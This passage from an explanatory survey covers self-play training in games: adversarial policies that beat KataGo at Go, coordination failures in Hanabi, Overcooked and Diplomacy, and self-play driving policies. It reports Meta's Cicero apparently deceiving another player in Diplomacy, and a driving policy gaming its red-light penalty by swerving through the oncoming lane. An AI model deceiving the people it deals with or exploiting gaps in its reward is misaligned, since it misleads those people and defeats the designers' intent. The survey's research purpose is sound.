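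"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can contain very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each player can signal *n* bits through their moves while either player can still win. Then 2ⁿ strategies can be told apart by their opening moves. After the opening, the players follow a prearranged list of who beats whom, and the designated loser gives up. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies. In Go, each player can signal about 1,000 bits through the order in which they fill their half of the board, so there is a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

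Nobody would normally play these strategies, since they involve losing on purpose. The proof shows that such cycles exist, but not that cycles get smaller as strategies get stronger, which Czarnecki and colleagues test separately.

### What the shape implies for population size

In an idealized game whose strategies fall into layers, every strategy beats all those in lower layers, and cycles occur only within a layer. If one layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, a learner that has to beat only its latest self can cycle through them forever. To beat every member of a population that contains all three, it has to find a strategy from a higher layer.

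Progress is guaranteed if each new strategy beats the whole population and the population is at least as large as the widest layer. Once the strongest member is above the widest layer, the population only needs to be as large as that member's layer, so training that starts higher up needs fewer opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that imitating people and using search both provide this head start, which might explain why plain self-play was enough for AlphaZero.

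AlphaStar's dependence on human games fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which a learner without human examples never discovers a workable plan. A designer also cannot use the result to choose a population size in advance, because measuring the layers requires examining the entire game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the shape on nine games. Eight were small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each, they generated up to 2,000 players by varying search depth and random choices, and had them all play each other. They calculated an equilibrium, grouped the players it included into the top cluster, removed them, and repeated this until no players remained. In all eight games, the clusters were largest at intermediate skill levels.

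They then trained populations of different sizes, always replacing the oldest member with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but almost all populations above some critical size reached the strongest strategies. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling.

This is good evidence for small board games where both players see everything. It is weaker for larger games, and the sample deliberately included players that tried to lose, so that the bottom of the spinning top would appear. The data for the ninth game, StarCraft II, came from AlphaStar's league. Early members of that league lost to nearly everyone because later ones had trained to beat them, so the shape partly reflects the training, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge.

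The shape also did not appear in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, or in Blotto, where players secretly divide forces between several fields. In Blotto, the clusters got larger towards the top because the strongest play mixes many strategies. So the claim may not extend to games where players need to be unpredictable.

### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI used a simpler training population for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy a building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting program, OpenAI Five. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. The program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones, without human games or separate exploiters. It faced earlier versions with higher scores more often, and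 a version's score fell whenever the current one beat it.

OpenAI Five's designers still guided it a good deal, for example by rewarding it for collecting resources and writing fixed scripts for buying items. It also played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams at The International, Dota 2's main tournament. Earlier versions had relied on large early fights. They could win in under 20 minutes, but if opponents avoided those fights and built up resources, they had no way to recover and often lost after 45 minutes or more. Later versions learned to gather resources when behind, and in April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0.

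OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days to see whether unusual play could beat it consistently. The program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun. Excluding those 3,140 games, its win rate was 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so at least one team beat it more than once.

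Berner and colleagues do not describe the event's winning tactics, so the results alone don't show whether the wins came from a repeatable weakness, strong play or luck. Czarnecki and colleagues do mention exploits that people found in OpenAI Five. The event was a better test for such weaknesses than AlphaStar's anonymous matches, because teams knew what they were facing and could try again.

Even a 99% record against people is weak evidence of how a program will perform in the worst case. OpenAI later trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. After two months and about a fifth of the original computation, it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

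Rerun also had trouble with Divine Rapier, a Dota 2 item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. When Rerun could buy the item from the start, its results worsened as it began using it. When OpenAI banned the purchase, its results kept improving. The original program had no such trouble, possibly because OpenAI added the item only after it had begun sharing all rewards equally among the five heroes. The order in which OpenAI introduced parts of the game may therefore have affected what the program could learn, even though both programs ended up with the same rules.

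## Go: superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

OpenAI Five's 42 defeats by the public didn't show whether people had found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. In Go, researchers have found several such weaknesses. Their main target was KataGo, a free program that David Wu first released in 2019 and that volunteers still help to train. KataGo trains much like AlphaZero. It is far stronger than any human player, but opponents that lose to amateurs can beat it.

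### The rules that matter here

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19×19. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and can't fill either one first.

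A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets extra points for moving second. Human players first remove "dead" stones, which they agree could not have escaped capture. The experiments instead use automatic scoring, which removes stones only from areas that are provably secure. Another rule, superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position.

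### Training an opponent for KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, as Gleave and colleagues had done with simulated wrestlers. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but had no access to the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

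In self-play, the search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the program itself would. That assumption would be wrong against KataGo, so the researchers changed the adversary's search. On the adversary's own turns, the search works much as AlphaZero's does. On KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's network and samples a move from that network's probabilities. Suppose a trap works only if KataGo replies with a blunder. An ordinary search would assume a good reply and abandon the trap. If KataGo's network gives the blunder a probability of 90%, the modified search follows it in about nine out of ten simulations and rates the trap highly.

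This method treats KataGo as if it didn't search, so it underestimates KataGo when it does. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search inside the adversary's own search, but this multiplies the computation needed by the amount of search KataGo uses.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first played early versions of KataGo. It moved on to later versions once it won often enough, and finally played the latest version with more and more search. It trained only on its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

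Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of simulations per move. Without search, the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human. The adversary used 600 visits in the main tests, and giving it more did not help.

### Passing too early

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Because of the scattered stones, KataGo got no points for most of its territory.

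Human players would have agreed that those stones were dead, but human custom probably does not explain KataGo's play. The researchers had switched off its options for human-style play, and it had trained on these scoring rules at least as often as on any others. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

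### The ring that KataGo fails to protect

Wang and colleagues next trained an adversary against the patched KataGo. This took 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimate is about 14% of KataGo's training. The adversary learned the cyclic attack, in which it places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary's other stones gradually surround the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as a human amateur easily would, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring and wins.

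The adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when it had 4,096 visits. It won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version with 4,096 visits, so the patch had not caused the weakness. More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, a setting at which one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

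For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. The spinning-top model of Czarnecki and colleagues suggests that such cycles occur mainly among players of similar skill. Here, the adversary's specific advantage against KataGo outweighs an enormous difference in overall skill.

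The researchers also looked for the weakness inside the network. They compared its activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with the ring broken. The activations were similar up to the 25th layer, but a few sets of them differed sharply in the 26th. Later training KataGo on ring positions changed the same sets. Auditors could examine those activations, but they would first have to know that rings were the problem.

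### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it often got the other programs' replies wrong.

People could adapt better. One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

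The human results matter more than the adversary's low win rates against other programs because they show that the attack is a general strategy that doesn't depend on a memorised sequence of moves or access to the victim's network. KataGo had been widely used for about three years, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

### Training on ring positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, a new version of the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

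In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether longer training on such positions would be enough. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the same adversary won only 3% at 4,096 visits. The researchers then trained another adversary that used a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and was still improving when they stopped training it.

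They also found a different weakness in the December network, which they call the gift attack. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones. It would normally capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position, so a group of the adversary's that had seemed dead survives. Giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without superko. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

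The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits at which this network becomes superhuman. Its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows. Pelrine made the attack work against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512, but with the larger ring he beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. After Wu added examples of the gift attack to training, the original gift adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May network at 512 visits.

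### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training a KataGo network and training an adversary, instead of adding positions by hand. They started with the network from 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the network and trained the adversary to beat it. They repeated this nine times.

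The network quickly learned to beat each adversary, usually winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and could still beat the earlier ones. But each new adversary found another form of the cyclic attack, for example by changing the size and position of the ring or the shape of the group inside. These changes make little difference to a human defender. The last adversary won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

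A second test used an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, from before it learned the ring attack, and trained it against the final network only. It learned another cyclic attack and won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096. Another new adversary, which started from the finished cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The training had therefore made KataGo harder to attack when it searched more, at least for these adversaries.

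The adversary that won 81% took 1,401 GPU-days to train, less than 5% of the 28,296 behind its victim. This comparison can mislead, because the victim's total includes KataGo's ordinary training and the adversaries from the earlier rounds. Retraining the victim in all nine rounds took only 282 GPU-days, about a fifth of what this one adversary took. Defending against a known attack takes little computation, but an attacker needs only one variation that the defender hasn't covered, and finding new variations to train against takes much more. Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victim.

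The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. The unmodified 2022 network won 66% of games against the final one when both had 4,096 visits, although the final network was still clearly superhuman.

The rounds also show that a failed attack does not mean the victim is secure. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against their victims, but the ninth could beat every victim from the earlier rounds, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful adversaries had got stuck improving a poor version of the attack. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against high levels of search, so an auditor with a smaller budget might have stopped too early to find it.

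### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the attack all use, or probably use, convolutional networks. These networks combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu suggested that KataGo had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, if a group forms a ring, the method might count the same liberties twice because information can travel round the ring in both directions.

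A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets each exchange information directly with all the others. Tseng and colleagues trained one with 16 layers, using self-play and the same inputs and outputs as KataGo. They estimate it reaches the level of the best human players at about 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

A cyclic adversary trained against the transformer won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack, and found this easier than attacking KataGo's December 2023 network.

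The researchers built a simpler test on an 11×11 board. In one position with a ring, Black was winning, but the transformer at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White only 1.7%. At 2,048 visits it also evaluated the original position correctly. The transformer should not have needed many layers to connect distant parts of such a small board, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

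### Measuring robustness

Each of the three defences partly worked, so whether they made the programs robust depends on how robustness is defined. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions.

A program is **human-robust** if an ordinary skilled player could not reliably improve its result by taking over some of its decisions. An observer who knows the whole game may choose when the player takes over, but the player must decide without hindsight. All the defended programs fail this test, because an amateur could capture the group inside the ring or decline to give away two stones.

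**Training-compute robustness** is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. It can also be expressed as a percentage of the victim's training computation. For a win rate of 50%, this percentage can't exceed 100, because training a copy of the victim would be enough. Researchers can't try every way of training an adversary, so the computation used in a successful attack is only an upper bound on the true value.

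**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more, compared with how quickly they improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. All the defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat such a copy. They improved faster against the gift attack and the two new adversaries from the second defence.

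The table summarizes these results. The last column shows the total computation used to train the adversary as a share of that used to train the victim. The adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Victim | Attack | Adversary's win rate, by victim's visits | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
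| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary, early start | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
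| After nine rounds | New adversary, late start | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The first share is 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation. By their figures, the May 2024 network's training-compute robustness is at most 9% for a 50% win rate at 65,536 visits.

The 467% for the vision transformer is high because the transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train, while the original adversary had already taken 2,223. Training the adversary further against the transformer took another 409 GPU-days. The attack shows that the transformer shares KataGo's weakness, but not that an adversary trained from scratch could find it with little compute.

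### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause. Both sides in self-play have the same strengths and blind spots. If neither recognises that a ring is in danger, neither will attack it, and their games provide no evidence that the ring needed protection. Training can then settle on a method for judging groups that works in almost every self-play game.

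The experiments rule out several simpler explanations. KataGo was superhuman and still lost most games at ten million visits, so neither weak play nor too little search explains the losses. The attack also works on programs from other developers. The transformer has the same weakness, so convolution isn't necessary for it. But that comparison involved only one transformer design, and Tseng and colleagues say that a much deeper transformer or some other network might behave differently.

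It remains a conjecture that self-play itself causes the weakness. All the programs tested also use neural networks that learn from examples, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness may come from deep learning more generally. Their defences give some reason to think that self-play isn't the whole cause. KataGo trained on rings after the attack was discovered, and in the nine-round experiment 18% of the games were against an adversary that created them. The networks learned to handle the examples they met but still failed on variations that look much the same to people. A lack of suitable opponents can't fully explain these failures. However, all the networks had started from ordinary self-play, so they may have kept a flawed method and added exceptions to it.

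A better test would train several programs from scratch with the same network, search and total computation, varying only how each program gets its training opponents. One group would use plain self-play. Another would use a population with either dedicated exploiters, as in AlphaStar's league, or response oracles. Researchers would then freeze each program and train new adversaries against it, using the same amount of computation for each and testing several search levels. They would have to repeat each run because the results can depend on chance early in training.

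If only the self-play programs lost to rings, self-play would be the likely cause. If both groups did, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as how neural networks generalise. A third group could learn from positions with known results, including many kinds of rings, without playing any games during training. If that group failed on new rings too, the weakness could arise without self-play.

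Such a test could start at a smaller scale than KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional program to compare with the transformer. Its training took 121 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation behind the 2022 KataGo, and it was already highly vulnerable to the transformer's adversary. They propose trying response oracles or the method behind DeepNash, but tested neither. Training with populations would not guarantee success. The nine-round experiment was a small step in that direction, and its adversaries kept using variations of one attack.

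### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. In May 2024 its developers began releasing a larger type of network. Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software would have needed extra work to support it. KataGo's training website lists more strong networks from March and April 2026, including a much larger one that KataGo now uses for self-play. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks and that they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

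This evidence does not show whether the newer networks can withstand a new adversary. The ratings on KataGo's website come from games between KataGo networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to the site. The site uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but these are a different kind of opponent from the adversaries in the experiments. The earlier transformer's defeats are also a reason not to assume that the new design has removed the weakness.

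Changes to network design have helped somewhat. Tseng and colleagues cite ResTNet, a 2024 network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It handled a set of known ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but it still made mistakes. Known positions are an easier test than an adversary that can adapt to the new network. There appears to be no published test of a newly trained adversary against a KataGo network released after May 2024, or against any later defence.

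## Diplomacy and driving: self-play policies among people

In the two-player zero-sum games covered so far, a policy only has to win. Drivers, cooks in a shared kitchen and allies in a board game also have to act as others expect. A policy trained only with copies of itself may rely on conventions that people don't share, so good results in self-play poorly predict how it will perform with people.

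### More than one equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same average result, and a policy from any of them secures that result whatever the opponent does, so it does not matter which equilibrium self-play finds. It can matter when the players' interests partly coincide. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each earns a point if both keep left or both keep right. Both outcomes are equilibria. Self-play settles on one of them by chance and earns the full point every time. But if one run settles on left and another on right, drivers from the two runs earn nothing when they meet, although each follows an equilibrium policy.

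*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so players from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-play avoids this by training each player as if the partner might have shuffled the labels of the nine identical levers. The player then can't rely on any particular one of them, so the tenth lever becomes the best choice, and two strangers who reason this way score 0.9 every time.

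### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. They try to build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Self-play programs reach superhuman scores with their training partners, partly through private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. A new partner would think the hint was about blue cards.

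Other-play breaks such codes by shuffling the colours for one of the two players at the start of each training game, so "blue" no longer has a fixed meaning. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), the resulting players usually hint at the rank of a card that is ready to play. Hu and colleagues report that their players work well with other programs and with people. But the designer has to specify which features of the game are interchangeable. Hinting by rank is also a convention, and a partner who is used to colour hints may have to learn it.

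In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many dishes as possible. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the game and trained a model to imitate human players. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human model they did significantly worse than agents that had trained with it. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. The agents trained with the human model did better because they adapted to what the person was doing.

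Population training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a population-trained agent whose human partner wanted to make tomato soup. The agent kept adding onions, which produced worthless mixed soups. Its training partners had followed different conventions, but all of them were trying to maximise the score, and none simply preferred tomatoes. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent instead trains with partners chosen to follow different conventions. In one kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human, though the result was barely statistically significant.

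### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy is a much larger test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. On each turn, all players secretly write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their orders. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squares.

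Diplomacy is a zero-sum game, but any two players can gain together at the expense of a third. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so allies have to agree on who attacks and who supports. Either arrangement can be stable, but a player who expects one will fail with an ally who follows the other.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so one network proposes a few candidates for each player. A second network estimates the value of the resulting positions. The program then calculates an approximate equilibrium for that turn, using the regret rule that poker programs use, and trains both networks on the result. It also varies the best candidates to find new ones, as in the double oracle method.

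The researchers first tried a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Their program, DORA, averaged 78% of the score, after a correction for luck, over 26 games against top human players who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. But an opponent trained against a frozen copy of DORA won 90.5% of games.

In the seven-player game, a program's score depended on which programs it played against. The table shows the average score of one program playing against six copies of another, where an even share would be 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program based on human games. The "human-started" program began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

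| Single player | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started program | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone SearchBot among DORAs was almost wiped out, while a lone DORA among SearchBots did somewhat worse than average. This alone doesn't show that DORA plays by different conventions, because six strong programs would probably beat a weaker outsider whatever their conventions. The researchers got better evidence by repeating the training with a different random starting point. Each version scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other, when an equally strong player with compatible habits should have scored about 14%. Self-play had produced players that were incompatible with each other as well as with programs that had learned from people.

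### Staying close to human play

Self-play can lead a program away from human play even if it starts from human games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a program that started that way became steadily worse at predicting human moves as training went on. The paper therefore keeps the program close to a fixed network trained to imitate people throughout self-play. DeepNash uses a similar constraint to prevent cycling, and AlphaStar used one to make good strategies easier to find. In Diplomacy, the constraint mainly serves to keep the program to conventions that people understand.

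Let τ(*a*) be the probability that the imitator gives to move *a*, and let *Q*(*a*) be the move's expected value. The program looks for the policy π with the highest average value after deducting a penalty:

λ · Σ π(*a*) · log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

The penalty is zero if π copies human play exactly and grows as the two move apart. The constant λ sets its strength. The best compromise is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ)

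where ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose people choose the first of two moves 80% of the time and the second 20%, and that the moves are worth 0 and 1. With λ at 1, the weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, so the program plays the second move about 40% of the time. With λ at 0.25, the second weight rises to 0.2 × 54.6 = 10.9, and the program plays that move 93% of the time.

The penalty explains why the program doesn't always take the better move. With λ at 1, always playing the second move would score 1 point minus a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a total of −0.61. Copying people would score 0.2 with no penalty. The 40% mix scores about 0.30 after the penalty. Under the formula, the program also never makes a move to which the imitator gives zero probability, however valuable the move is.

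A move's value in Diplomacy depends on what the other six players do, so the program repeatedly applies a version of the formula to all seven players, updating the values each time. The full version has an extra term that matters less as the repetitions continue.

Human players differ in how far they depart from common habits, so no single λ suits everyone. The new program, Diplodocus, assumes a range of values from 0.0001 to 0.1 when it predicts the players' moves, then usually chooses its own with λ at 0.0001. At that setting, an advantage of 0.001 in expected score multiplies the odds of choosing one move over another by about 22,000. Diplodocus therefore expects others to behave more or less like people and picks a strong reply.

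### Diplodocus and its human opponents

Two versions of Diplodocus, called Low and High after the values of λ used in training, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The table compares the programs by average score and by a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opposition. BRBot trained only to beat the imitator.

| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
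|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each program played 50 games, and the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. The results support the conclusion that Diplodocus plays at expert level among these players and that DORA, which trained without human data, is only about average.

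Three experts also reviewed games without knowing which program had played. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and the one they would most like to work with. But one called Diplodocus-Low's overall play "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". The first expert wanted it as an ally partly because it seemed "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances", but added that this might make it exploitable. The expert also noticed that it appeared to reconsider its alliances every turn. DORA seemed to predict people's actions poorly and didn't account for their wish for revenge.

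### Cicero and the dispute over deception

Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, plays the full game, in which players negotiate by text message. A planning system related to the one in Diplodocus chooses Cicero's moves and predicts the other players' moves, and a language model writes messages that fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

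Meta's researchers said they had designed Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception. They described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then assured England it would help defend that area. They consider this planned deception.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deceiving. Cicero makes a new plan every turn, so it can break a promise that matched its plan when it sent the message. That defence covers changes of mind, but not a case where Cicero already planned the attack when it reassured England. The messages alone don't reveal the plan, but an auditor could settle such cases by comparing each message with the plan recorded when it was sent. A sincere promise that Cicero drops a turn later may still mislead the player left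 undefended as much as a lie would.

### Learning to drive without human drivers

The Diplomacy results suggest that self-play needs human data to work among people, but a large study of simulated driving seems to suggest the opposite. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving policy entirely through self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics chips. Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on altered versions of eight artificial maps.

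A single network of six million weights controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each receives rewards for reaching its goals and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movements. The simulator sets these rewards and penalties at random for each road user, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. When the network controls one road user, it receives that road user's settings and destination but no one else's, so it has to cope with drivers whose intentions are hidden from it. The random settings give self-play some of the variety of a league without the need to store hundreds of opponents.

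The policy beat the best earlier programs on three public benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. In Waymax, which uses scenes from real roads, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that their policy could have avoided five. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they blamed none of these on the policy.

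The paper's abstract says the real-world tests took place "amidst human drivers", but the benchmarks control the other cars with versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed mainly from the gap to the car ahead. In Waymax, the other cars follow the paths of recorded drivers, but the formula sets their speed. The results are good evidence that the policy can deal with unfamiliar roads and simple traffic, but much weaker evidence that it can deal with people.

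The policy also drove an average of more than three million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures aren't comparable. Every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, set to prioritise safety, so the policy drove among partners that shared its habits, as DORA did when it played against copies of itself. The researchers had also reduced the random disturbances and let the policy adjust its controls more often.

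The study did not use human driving data, but its designers put human knowledge into the rewards, which directly encourage driving in lane and obeying signals. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine reward terms that the designers had to tune individually. Designers can use rewards like these to rule out many strange conventions in advance, but only the ones they think of.

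### Traffic rules in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) applied Gigaflow's approach to a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use a policy on a real car. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on much less driving. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The failures of these weaker policies show which rules self-play can miss, but not that Gigaflow's policy has the same faults.

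The policy received no penalty for crossing the line where a side road joins a main road, because drivers should stop there only when they need to give way. To find out whether it had learned the rule anyway, the researchers built 63 scenes in which a car on the main road and one on the side road would collide unless one of them changed speed. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, when the one on the side road should have. When the researchers hid the lines from both cars, the outcome changed in only one scene. The two copies of the policy had a reliable way to avoid each other that apparently didn't depend on the line, and a human driver on the side road wouldn't know about it.

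The policy also behaved inconsistently at pedestrian crossings. It stopped in 39% of scenes where a pedestrian was waiting. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind in 71% and cut in front in 15%.

The policy also exploited a gap in the red-light rule. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the policy drove round the line through the oncoming lane. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red, but they haven't found a general way to define whether a car has given way properly. For rules like that, they propose learning from human driving.

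### Half an hour of human data

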